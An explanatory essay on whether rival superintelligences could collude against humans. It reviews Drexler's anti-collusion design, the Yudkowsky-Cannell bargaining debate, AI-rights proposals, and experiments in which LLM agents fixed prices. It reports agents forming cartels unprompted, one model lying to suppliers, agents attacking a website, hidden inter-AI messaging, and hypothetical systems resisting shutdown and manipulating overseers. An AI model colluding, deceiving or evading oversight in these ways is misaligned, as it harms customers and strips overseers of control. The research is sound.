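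In one ending of AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, the leading American and Chinese systems negotiate what their governments believe is a peace agreement. The systems use it to hand power to a successor that serves them instead of the two countries. The scenario illustrates how superintelligences could cooperate and leave humans out, but it is not evidence that they are likely to do so.

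### The advantage of talking faster

Ruthenis finds it plausible that superintelligences could read each other's code or jointly build a successor, but thinks they wouldn't need to do either to cooperate. Powerful groups that hate each other often exploit a weaker group together, and Ruthenis thinks this is because they can communicate better with each other than with the group they exploit. They can exchange many offers in the time the weaker group needs to make one.

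Ruthenis gives the example of a pre-industrial tribe whose land attracts two rival colonial powers. A tribesman knows where the resources are and offers to help one power trap the other in return for protection. That power considers the offer seriously. But before meeting him again, it meets its rival many times about borders, trade and other matters. In one of these meetings it hints at the tribesman's offer to gain an advantage, which makes the rival suspicious and the trap less likely to work. Eventually the rival makes a counter-offer better than anything the tribe could provide, and the two powers divide the land between them.

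Superintelligences could probably negotiate thousands of times faster than any human government, and could hide messages to each other in ordinary text or computer code. The argument that they could cooperate and leave humans out does not depend on unusual decision theory or perfect verification, so it would also apply to systems only somewhat more capable than people.

A commenter replied to Ruthenis that colonial powers fought one another and that tribes chose sides. The Cherokee, for instance, fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, and their choice of allies seems to have mattered. Ruthenis answered by asking how often colonized peoples ended up better off by cleverly playing both sides. The history supports both of them. Rivalry between the powers sometimes protected a tribe for several decades, but usually only while the powers were still fighting and needed local help.

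### Conditions that help or hinder collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people could design AI systems in a way that prevents collusion. He made the argument in a report for Bostrom's institute and repeated it in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He would divide the work among many AI systems rather than build a single superintelligent agent. Some systems would compete to propose plans, others would compete to find problems with them, and humans would choose. Specialized systems would then carry out the chosen plan in small steps while different ones monitored the budget, the schedule and compliance with the law. Each system could be extremely capable without needing to be trustworthy on its own.

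Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposite ones that make it harder, shown in the first two columns of this table. The third column applies them to superintelligences owned by rival states, which Drexler's list does not cover.

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | Superintelligences owned by rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few systems need to take part | Many systems need to take part | Two might be enough |
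| It can succeed without everybody | One defector can ruin it | An informer could expose a secret plot, but might not stop an open takeover |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | They are diverse or have opposing goals | They have different owners, but probably similar training |
| They can communicate freely | Information passes only through limited channels | No single authority controls the channels |
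| They make repeated decisions and can see what others do | They make single decisions and see little | They would deal with one another for years |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack knowledge that matters for strategy | They would need a lot of this knowledge to do their jobs |

Inside one organization, the designer can choose nearly everything in the second column. A system that answers one question and then forgets it cannot build up trust. Drexler also suggests denying the systems a shared clock, so they cannot coordinate the timing of their actions, and rerunning them from saved copies to see whether small changes in the question expose a lie. The designer can use as many critics as its resources allow, and any one of them could reveal a plot.

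Having more systems helps less if they are alike. Suppose each has an independent 10 percent chance of informing on the others. A plot between two systems then has an 81 percent chance of staying secret, and a plot among twenty has a 12 percent chance. If all twenty are copies that make the same decision, the plot's chance of staying secret rises to 90 percent. Drexler accepts that copies may need to count as a single source of information, so he wants the systems to have different training and tasks.

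Rival states could impose some of these conditions on their own systems, but not on how those systems interact with each other. A superintelligence that defended American computer networks against a Chinese one would have to observe it, remember what it did and predict what it would do next. A system that forgot everything after each question would be useless for this. If only one state accepted such restrictions, it might lose the conflict it built its system to win.

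Rivalry between states makes collusion harder in two ways. States have strong reasons to hide their systems' code from each other, and each would reward its own system for exposing a plot by the other side's. An officer in Washington would believe such a report about a Chinese system far more readily than a manager would believe one about another of the company's own products. But these obstacles weaken as the systems get better at espionage and at deceiving their owners. On balance, Drexler's conditions seem to favor collusion between states' superintelligences, even if he is right that a careful designer could prevent it among the components of one architecture.

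Drexler points out that he only has to show that some arrangements can prevent collusion, because his critics claim that none can. An example of an arrangement that fails therefore does not refute him. But his argument shows at most that safe arrangements exist, and does not give a reason to expect that competing governments would end up with one.

### Strong enough to help, too weak to conspire

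Yudkowsky and Drexler argued about this online in 2022. Yudkowsky saw some hubris in expecting to make twenty entities much smarter than oneself betray one another when they would all be better off cooperating. He thought they might find a strategy their overseers had missed, which might simply be to cooperate. Drexler replied that this was not an argument against his proposal, and that dismissing a promising approach to safety required something like a theorem.

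Yudkowsky did not claim to have proved that superintelligences would cooperate with one another. He agreed that there could be a group in which one betrayed the rest, but doubted that present training methods would produce such a group, or that the betrayal would help humans. He also accepted that developers might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating, but asked what anyone would do with those systems that could stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later.

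Drexler replied that systems without broad superintelligence could still be excellent at engineering, planning and simulated attacks. People could use them to build physical defenses before any hostile system existed, and could give the defenders far more resources than any attacker would have. Any plans a more powerful AI system made would then have limited effect.

Yudkowsky preferred to build one system that reasoned only about a narrow engineering problem, with an alarm that would go off if it began to reason about minds. Drexler's approach rules out such an alarm, because systems that look for one another's lies must constantly reason about minds and deception. This is a real drawback, although Yudkowsky also rated the chances of his own alternative as poor.

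By the end, they disagreed mainly about timing. Drexler's approach could work if there is a period when AI systems are good enough to build strong defenses but not good enough to conspire, and if that period is long enough to finish the defenses. Competition between states would tend to shorten it, since each would hurry to replace its weaker systems with stronger ones.

### Do the systems have opposing interests?

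Jacob Cannell, who took part in the same discussion, objected that misaligned systems had no more reason to cooperate with each other than with humans. Each would want to remake the universe in its own way, so whatever one gained another would lose. Any alliance would be temporary, and the stronger member would turn on the weaker as soon as it could win.

Another participant replied that this was not a game of pure conflict, and Yudkowsky agreed. Suppose a system values getting the universe at 1 and anything else at 0.

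| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gets the universe | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B gets the universe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Humans switch both off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both systems would rather remove the humans and toss a coin for the universe, which is worth 0.5 to each, than let humans switch them both off. They therefore share an interest in preventing that shutdown, even though they disagree about the other two outcomes. This is not a game of pure conflict, in which the two systems' payoffs would add up to the same total in every row.

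A war between two superintelligences might also destroy things that both wanted. If a system valued the first half of the universe more than the second, it would prefer a certain half to an even chance of getting everything. For example, if value grew with the square root of resources, half the universe would be worth 71% as much as all of it, and an even chance of getting everything would be worth 50% as much.

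Cannell replied that the table treats humans as an obstacle when they are a third player who might win. If humans are included, A and the humans have as much reason to ally against B as A and B have to ally against the humans. He expected partly aligned systems to unite around human interests, much as the democracies and their partners united against the Axis in the Second World War. Another commenter objected that the Soviet Union, which was not a democracy, did much of the fighting.

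Cannell was right that the systems would not automatically ally against us, though wrong that their interests would be strictly opposed. Which alliance forms depends on what each party can offer and whether the others can rely on it.

Developers might try to prevent an alliance by giving two systems exactly opposite goals. Yudkowsky accepted that at least one of them might then have a reason to defect, but he thought that giving systems opposite goals required much more control than current methods provide. Cannell thought it would be easy to reverse a goal. Developers can easily reverse the score they use in training, but the same score can produce different goals, so two systems trained on opposite scores could still have a great deal in common.

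### Could humans make a better offer?

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose A and B are equally powerful and can remove the humans and split everything, getting 0.5 each. A could instead join the humans against B. That alliance would win with probability q, and A would then give the humans a share s. If it lost, B would take everything. A gains from siding with the humans only if

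q(1 − s) > 0.5.

If human help raises A's chance of winning, q, from 0.5 to 0.7 and the humans ask for a share of 0.2, A expects 0.56 with their help and 0.5 without it, so it should accept. The humans could ask for almost 0.29 before A would do better to refuse. If their help leaves q at 0.5, A never gains by accepting, however little they ask for.

Humans would therefore be most valuable as allies while the systems still depended on people to run power stations and chip factories. Their bargaining power would shrink as robots took over this work. The destruction from a war would also weaken the humans' offer. If fighting B destroyed 15 percent of everything, A's 0.56 would fall to about 0.48, and A would do better to stay with B.

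B can also make a counter-offer. If A sides with the humans, B has only a 30 percent chance of winning, so it should be willing to give A anything up to 0.7 to avoid the fight. It might offer 0.6 and keep 0.4. The humans could beat that by lowering their demand from 0.2 to 0.1, but B could raise its offer again. The humans would have to ask for nothing to match an offer of 0.7, so B can always outbid them for A's support.

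However, once B has offered A 0.6, the humans can turn to B. If their help is worth as much to B as it was to A, joining them gives B 0.56 instead of 0.4. A would then have to raise its own offer to B, which would make joining the humans attractive to A again. No division between A and B can end this, because each would need 0.7 to have no reason to join the humans, and there is only 1 to share. As long as no agreement is final, humans with something valuable to contribute can keep bargaining.

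That is why commitments in code matter so much to Yudkowsky's argument. If A and B can bind themselves to an even split before the humans make their first offer, there will be no second round of bargaining. The speed Ruthenis describes could have a similar effect, since the two systems might settle everything before a government could respond. If they cannot bind themselves, either might abandon the other for a better offer, as human conspirators might.

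An alliance with humans also requires trust. After defeating B, the humans might switch A off and keep its share. A gets 0.56 only if they keep their promise, so it would need to be about 89 percent sure of that to prefer the alliance. The humans could be even less sure of A, because it would be the most powerful system left and nothing would force it to hand over their 0.2. Yudkowsky adds that if humans understood a superintelligence well enough to know it would keep its word, they could bargain with just that one, or build one they knew would cooperate, and would not need a rivalry between several.

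Still, humans often cooperate with people whose minds they can't read. They start with small deals, find out who keeps them, and rely on courts to handle those who don't.

### Could law bring humans into the bargain?

Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that law could make such deals possible between humans and AI systems. Their article concerns AGI that can make and carry out long plans. Goldstein also co-wrote *The Polarity Problem*.

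They think current law pushes humans and AI systems toward conflict. Companies own AI systems and will usually want to switch off or retrain a misaligned one. If a system shares 40 percent of its owner's goals, the owner would rather have a replacement that shares 80 percent. The system can expect this, so it has reason to resist, which gives humans more reason to act first. In their model this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best strategy is to disempower or destroy the other. Threatening to punish the system does little to deter it, because it already expects to be switched off or retrained.

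Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AI systems a right not to be switched off would not solve the problem. The right would make AI systems better off only by making humans worse off, and humans could not convincingly promise to respect it forever. A contract between the two sides not to destroy each other would not work either, because if one side broke it, the other would no longer exist to sue.

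One proposal would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. Humans might give a system computing power in exchange for a cancer treatment, and each side would gain a little. If both expected many more such trades, peace would be worth more to them than victory. A system with property would also have something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter it.

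This depends on humans having something to sell. Like the Foresight Institute, Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage. In an online discussion of the article, Salib gave the example of an AI system whose only goal is to find prime numbers, and which pays people to maintain its servers so that it can use every chip for the search. A critic replied that AI systems could keep producing cheaper and more specialized workers until no job was worth giving to a person. Salib and Goldstein expect humans to remain useful for longer than many people assume, but they do not claim this will last forever, and they call the rights no panacea.

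Their model has two sides, humans and AI systems. With several superintelligences, legal rights would give A years of evidence about whether humans keep their promises, which would strengthen humans' position in the three-party bargain. But A and B could also trade with each other, probably on a much larger scale, and could become rich enough not to need human customers. No court would enforce a contract between them to overthrow humanity, but they would not need a court if they could verify each other's code.

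*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that superintelligences in different jurisdictions would value a legal order as protection from one another as well as from humans. This is plausible while they are about equally strong, but the protection would have to work across borders. An American court could protect a Chinese system's property in Virginia, but not its data centers in China, and during a crisis either government might seize the property of the other's system. Rival states would first have to agree to respect each other's systems, which could be as hard as agreeing to limit them.

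Some versions of the proposal would also give up the control that people were trying to keep. *Against Coercion* would make an AI system's ownership of its weights and essential computers as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. If its operators could no longer change or switch off a misaligned system, they would have lost control of it by law. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that this is avoidable because courts already balance one right against another and could order a shutdown after a fair hearing. That might work for a system that the police could switch off, but a superintelligence would have to accept the verdict, or other superintelligences would have to be willing to enforce it.

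If just one of the superintelligences were aligned, it could bargain on humanity's behalf. It could read the others' code, make promises that they could verify, and demand a share for people in return for its cooperation. If twenty equally powerful systems divided everything evenly and one of them acted for humanity, people would get a twentieth of the universe, which is far more than they have now. Reliable agreements among superintelligences would then be good for us, since they would prevent a war that might kill everyone. Yudkowsky's twenty systems leave humanity out because none of them is aligned, which is much more likely if their developers trained them all in the same way.

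## What do experiments with present-day AI agents show about cooperation among AIs?

Nobody can yet test whether superintelligences would cooperate with each other and leave humans out. But since 2023, researchers have had language models run shops and play simple games in which the models can help or betray each other. To support Yudkowsky's argument fully, such experiments would have to show that AI systems can cooperate, and that they do so without being told to, with systems from other developers, and against the humans they work for. There is good evidence that current models can cooperate, often without being told to. The evidence about models from different developers is mixed, and there is very little evidence of models cooperating against their own operators.

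### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a group of AI agents can go wrong. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when two rescue drones both search one valley and neither searches the next. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when two countries' systems escalate a dispute that both countries would have done better to settle. In collusion, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete, as when two shops' pricing systems keep prices high.

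The ability to cooperate can prevent conflict between AI systems, but it can also let them collude. If an American and a Chinese superintelligence could make reliable promises to each other, they could keep a peace treaty or work together to overthrow both governments. Evidence that AI systems cooperate well should therefore reassure people who mainly fear war between obedient systems, but worry those who mainly fear misaligned ones.

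### Two shops and no agreement

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 each set the price of one firm's product for 300 periods. Each agent could see both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. The researchers told each agent to maximize long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion or say that its competitor was a computer. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

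Fish and colleagues tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were lower when the agents were told that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. In February 2026, the researchers did another 21 runs with a much more capable model, GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had led to higher prices. This table compares prices and profits in the last 50 periods with those that economic theory predicts for competing firms and for a monopolist that owned both firms.

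| | Average price | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Competing firms (theory) | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| Two GPT-5.2 agents | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| Monopolist (theory) | 1.92 | 33.75 |

The agents earned 22 percent more than competing firms would have, at their customers' expense.

The agents' reasoning about avoiding price wars explains part of this. When Fish and colleagues returned to an early point in the GPT-4 runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to respond to a competitor's price changes by moving their own prices in the same direction. Firms run by people can keep prices high in the same way without making an agreement.

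Mistakes may explain some of the high prices but are unlikely to explain all of them. GPT-4 agents sometimes charged more than a monopolist would, which reduces everyone's profit, so even a cartel would have no reason to do it. But GPT-4 priced almost perfectly when it was the only seller in a market.

The experiment is good evidence that AI agents can reach a cooperative result without being told to, but both agents always ran on the same model, so it is not evidence that agents from different developers would do the same. It also provides little evidence about whether agents would cooperate against the humans in charge. The customers lost money, but the agents were doing what their owners had asked, and the owners gained.

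Collusion can be much more explicit when agents can talk. The forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes auctions in which sellers had a chat channel. DeepSeek R1, one of the sellers, proposed minimum prices to the others and asked them to agree.

### When the sellers differ

Rival superintelligences would probably differ from each other more than two copies of GPT-5.2 do. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much differences between agents affect collusion, with agents running on DeepSeek-R1. As in the previous experiment, the agents set prices repeatedly without knowing how demand worked. The researchers made some agents patient and others short-sighted by telling them to maximize profit over a long or short period.

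| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and an older type of learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |
| Two patient agents, one running on a smaller model | 21% |

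Most of these results fit Drexler's view that collusion is harder when there are many systems, when they are of different kinds, and when they know little about each other. For example, the older algorithm could not interpret the price signals that the language model used to suggest cooperation, so the two never settled on high prices.

The results are less reassuring about superintelligences held by rival states. There might be only two or three such systems, and collusion was strongest among two or three sellers. If Bostrom and Yudkowsky are right, the systems would also have long-term goals and so resemble the patient agents. A difference in ability did not prevent collusion. When one agent ran on a model less than half the size of the other's, it followed the larger model's lead, although the two took longer to settle on a price. A superintelligence might likewise cooperate with a weaker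 one instead of fighting it.

Keppo and colleagues also found that telling GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion affected their behavior. An owner could therefore discourage collusion by forbidding it, if the system obeys.

### Programs that read each other

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) comes closest to testing whether AI systems could cooperate by reading each other's code. The researchers gave several models 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 84 percent of the time even after the researchers had replaced every name in the code with meaningless characters.

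In the main experiment, pairs of agents wrote programs to play on their behalf. All the agents ran on Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Before each ten-round match, each program received the opposing program's code. After the match, both agents could study what had happened and rewrite their programs. Each pair played ten matches in a row, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated the procedure ten times for each pairing. A program earned 30 points if both programs cooperated in all ten rounds, and 10 points if both defected in all ten.

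The researchers told some agents to maximize their score without deceiving or exploiting anyone, others to maximize it by any means, and others to use deception wherever it helped. The first, cooperative group did reasonably well. Other agents exploited them to some extent, but the deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents.

The programs made the most use of each other's code in the first match, and much less afterward. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon found that simple reciprocity worked almost as well as anything else. A program called Tit-for-Tat, for example, cooperates at first and then copies its opponent's last move, so it doesn't need to read any code. The experiment is evidence that AI agents can cooperate, but most of the cooperation seems to have come from repeated play rather than promises written in code.

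Agents also cooperated less successfully in a harder game, in which two players collected colored coins on a grid and could hurt each other by taking coins of the wrong color. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to simulate evolution, in which higher-scoring kinds of agent became more common. In the coin game, agents that simply maximized their score replaced all the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable.

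*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament between human-written programs in which analyzing an opponent's code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored the code. A later tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead.

A superintelligence would be much better at analyzing code than today's agents, but its opponent would also be much larger and harder to read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents avoided this problem because they exchanged only short programs and kept the models that wrote them private. Two superintelligences could similarly put a shared pool of money or computers under the control of a simple program that both could check. Each would then have to verify the program but not the other's mind. This would be enough for a limited deal, but a plan to overthrow humans would be harder to delegate to a simple program.

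### Models from different developers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) had 25 models play 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 percent of the time, even after its opponent had betrayed it. With the same rules and wording, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 percent of the time. Knowing which company developed a model helped predict how often it cooperated.

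This does not necessarily mean that models prefer partners from their own developer. If Anthropic's models cooperated with everyone and OpenAI's with no one, the developer would predict cooperation perfectly without any favoritism. But big differences in how often developers' models cooperate could still prevent an alliance, because a system that usually cooperates does badly against one that usually doesn't. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments in which successful players multiplied. In one where further rounds were unlikely, Google's Gemini cooperated 2.2 percent of the time and OpenAI's model 95.7 percent. Gemini spread, and OpenAI's model was almost eliminated.

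In the ten-round game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated through the ninth round and defected in the tenth, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. Superintelligences might have a similar incentive to betray each other once they had defeated humans, unless they had already handed power to a successor they had built together.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has run the most lifelike competitions between different developers' models. In its Vending-Bench Arena, models run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and can email one another. One game in July 2026 included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by the blogger Reece (2026). The models were all buying drinks for $1.50, and Sol suggested that none of them sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut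 its own price to $2.14.

Sol had a strong incentive to undercut the agreed price. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that customers in the arena almost always choose the cheapest options. If the three sellers had divided the customers equally at $2.15, each would have earned about 22 cents per customer in the market. At $2.14, Sol could earn 64 cents from nearly every customer until the others reacted. The American and Chinese models had made an agreement without being told to, but it failed at once because nothing made Sol keep it.

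Willingness to collude has varied a lot between models. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 and was the only one of the three to propose fixing prices. In other simulated businesses, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of twelve runs. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

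Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 come from three different developers, and none of them colluded in the four games they played together. This is a small sample, since even if each game had a 50 percent chance of producing a cartel, there would be about a 6 percent chance of seeing none in four games. Opus 5.5's thirty refusals are better evidence that the model had changed, but it had not become honest in general, because it still lied to suppliers about what their competitors charged.

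### Do models favor other AIs over humans?

AI systems might side with one another against humans if they generally preferred AI. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) had models choose between products or between academic papers based on descriptions written either by people or by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly chose the items with machine-written descriptions. Laurito and colleagues warn that AI agents making economic decisions could discriminate against humans in general.

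*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined these data and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text, so the preference seems to extend to text from other models. That makes it relevant to cooperation between systems from different developers. But a preference for another system's writing is very different from a goal of increasing that system's power. At most, one might guess that two governments' systems would be more persuaded by each other's proposals than by those of human officials.

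Models are also biased in favor of AI as a subject. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that changing a job's title to an AI-related one, with every other detail the same, raised the salary that models predicted by about 10 percent. Overestimating salaries for AI jobs does not show that models cooperate with other AIs.

None of these studies gave a model the chance to help another AI system against its own operator's interests. OpenAI's agents cooperated without permission when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack is better evidence of cooperation against people's wishes, but the agents all came from one developer.

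### What would be a more telling experiment?

These results could overstate or understate how much misaligned superintelligences would cooperate, because current models differ from them in several ways. Most of the agents were pursuing a goal a researcher had just given them, and small changes in wording affected how much they cooperated. They also learned about price wars and prisoner's dilemmas from human writing, so they may be imitating people. A superintelligence with stable goals of its own would have more reason to work out what served those goals.

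A superintelligence might also cooperate when today's models do not. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 study in which models that reasoned better were more likely to defect in games with only one round. This is evidence against the idea that intelligence alone makes AI systems cooperate. But it is consistent with Yudkowsky's view, because he expects superintelligences to cooperate by verifying each other's commitments, which an ordinary one-round game does not allow. Similarly, Sol's betrayal is weak evidence about what it would have done if its competitors could have checked its pricing code.

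Hammond and colleagues point out that developers mostly test their systems in isolation. A better experiment would put two models from different developers in the roles of Yudkowsky's designer and checker. Researchers would first train each model to have a hidden goal that differed from the other's and from what its overseer wanted. The designer would then write software, and the checker would review it for a reward. The designer could offer to advance the checker's hidden goal if the checker approved a flawed program, while the overseer could offer a larger reward for exposing the flaw. The researchers could vary whether the models can verify each other's promises and whether they come from the same developer.

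If more capable models colluded more often when they could verify promises, and the training was otherwise similar, that would support Yudkowsky. If checkers usually accepted the overseer's offer even then, that would support Cannell, who thought humans could be useful allies to one system against another.

The experiment would need many trials. If 300 independent trials produced no collusion, the true rate could still be about 1 percent, which would give a 63 percent chance of at least one case in 100 opportunities. Rival superintelligences might have thousands of opportunities, and a single successful plot could be enough for humans to lose control. The models might also detect that they were being tested, or pursue their recently trained goals less strongly than a superintelligence would pursue its own.

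## Could humans lose control even if every system obeyed its owner?

Suppose developers solve the problem that most worries Bostrom and Yudkowsky, so that every superintelligence does what its owner asks and none conspires with another. Several writers argue that people could still lose control, because competing owners would keep handing decisions to their machines until nobody could take them back. If these writers are right, rivalry is dangerous even when it doesn't lead developers to skimp on safety during development.

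### Two shipping companies

Two shipping companies might use AI systems to set prices, choose routes and sign contracts. At company A, the system spends one minute on each decision and a person then takes 59 minutes to approve it. Company B lets its system decide alone. A deal with 100 decisions in a row takes A 100 hours and B 100 minutes. If both buy systems ten times as fast, B needs only 10 minutes, but A still needs more than 98 hours. As AI improves, human approval puts a company further behind.

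Customers will tend to choose the faster company. In this table, each company's payoff is its percentage of the market, plus 10 points if people still make its decisions, because its owners value keeping people in charge as much as 10 points of market share. Company A's payoff comes first.

| | B keeps human approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human approval** | 60, 60 | 40, 70 |
| **A delegates** | 70, 40 | 50, 50 |

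This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both companies delegate and split the market as before, except that people no longer make the decisions. If the owners valued human decisions at more than 20 points, they would both keep them. But owners count only what human control is worth to themselves, not what it is worth to employees, customers and everyone else affected.

A company owner who refuses to delegate to AI systems keeps control, but the company shrinks. Governments face a similar choice when AI systems can plan industry, analyze intelligence or direct weapons. A government that is cautious about delegating may lose influence abroad.

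After twenty years of this, the companies may have no employees who know how to run a shipping line, and the ports may deal only with machines. A's owners could still switch off their system, but they would lose their customers to B. If all the owners switched off their systems at once, the shops would be empty within days. Nobody would control the arrangement as a whole, even though each system still obeyed its owner. This stretches the usual meaning of loss of control, but the practical result could be much the same.

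*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of control as permanent when people have no realistic way to regain influence over the direction of civilization, even if they remain numerous and prosperous and keep their formal authority. Dependence alone doesn't meet this test. A city's residents depend completely on its waterworks, for example, but they can still vote out the council that runs it.

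### Wages and copies

Bostrom begins his version of the argument, in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, with wages. An owner can copy a digital worker almost instantly. As long as each copy earns more than it costs to run, owners will make more of them, and competition among the copies will push their pay down toward that cost. If a copy costs $2 an hour to run, a person doing the same work can't expect to earn much more than that.

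Machines have mostly raised wages so far because they made human workers more productive. *Superintelligence 17* accepts this, but argues that it must change once a machine can do everything a person can. The guide also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects that machines will always complement somebody's work. People who grew rich by working with machines would pay others to be their coaches, companions and personal servants. That could give many people an income, though it would leave them dependent on the rich.

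Bostrom also worries about population growth among digital minds. Suppose 8 billion people and 1 billion digital minds each receive an equal share of a common fund. If the digital minds double every year, people's combined share falls from 89 percent to less than 1 percent in ten years. This would not happen if whoever created a digital mind had to support it from their own resources. A participant in the reading group pointed out that voting has the same problem, since anyone who could afford to copy voters could buy an election.

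Both population problems disappear if AI systems are property, with no votes and no claim on public money. The argument about wages remains, but it implies that the owners of capital will become extremely rich, which is not really a loss of control for them.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, tells a story in which even the owners lose control. Technology companies sell software that helps managers run their businesses. It works so well that managers let it run their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other because they can make deals faster that way. They eventually form a "production web" that can mine, build and manufacture without buying anything from outside. Most of their human workers leave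 with generous retirement packages.

People get cheap goods, so they struggle to show a court that anyone has harmed them. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or just keeping it happy. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

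Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. In the fastest version, the companies give homeowners free cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation. Every version ends the same way because competition keeps rewarding whoever produces fastest. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and that person soon catches up.

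But an obedient company could be as automated as its competitors and still serve its shareholders' interests, including their need for oxygen. The shareholders in the story lose partly because the systems are somewhat misaligned. Their companies' real objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters", tuned to whatever made the businesses productive.

Critch's story could happen even with fully obedient systems if each owner harms mostly other people. Suppose that 1,000 companies can each earn an extra $1 million by using up water worth $2 million, and that all the owners share the loss equally. Each owner gains $1 million and loses only $2,000 from its own use, so its system will recommend using the water. If every company does this, each owner gains $1 million and loses $2 million. Factories have polluted rivers for the same reason, and governments have often, though not always,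 managed to stop them. Critch's story therefore depends a good deal on whether governments can still enforce their laws against companies that work much faster than governments do, and on whether trying would drive business to other countries.

### Which systems spread?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) focuses more on what kind of AI systems competition would produce. Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three without children or genes, because companies use many different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever sells.

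Suppose one company tells its system never to break the law, and another tells its system not to get caught breaking it. The second system has more options, so it will sometimes make more money. Suppose also that 1 percent of systems begin with the looser instruction, and that every system always obeys its owner. If the systems with the looser instruction spread 10 percent faster in each round of copying, they will make up 54 percent of the total after 50 rounds and 99 percent after 100.

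Hendrycks calls the systems that win "selfish", meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He expects people to check the systems' work carefully at first. After months without a serious mistake, he predicts, companies will stop checking to save money, and later they will give the systems bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. He then stops assuming that the systems obey, and describes the most successful ones manipulating their overseers and persuading them that an off-switch is an unnecessary risk.

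It isn't clear that selection would go that far. Dogs became friendlier over thousands of years because people chose which ones to breed, and owners of AI systems would also prefer obedient ones. But Hendrycks points out that a product can spread either because it is useful or because it only appears useful. Selection would favor real obedience to the extent that buyers could distinguish it from apparent obedience, and misalignment is difficult to detect. Buyers would also have less reason to reject a system that reliably served them but harmed strangers. Competition among obedient systems could therefore cause a great deal of crime and pollution, even if no system ever rebelled.

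### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that large institutions serve people because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. If machines can do all this better and more cheaply, institutions can neglect people and still thrive. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend will not be enough to prevent this, and they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

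Much of their argument is about how losses in one area lead to losses in another. For example, a government might propose a law to protect human jobs. Companies that had already replaced their workers could spend some of the profits on lobbying and advertising against it, and if they won, they would have even more money for the next campaign.

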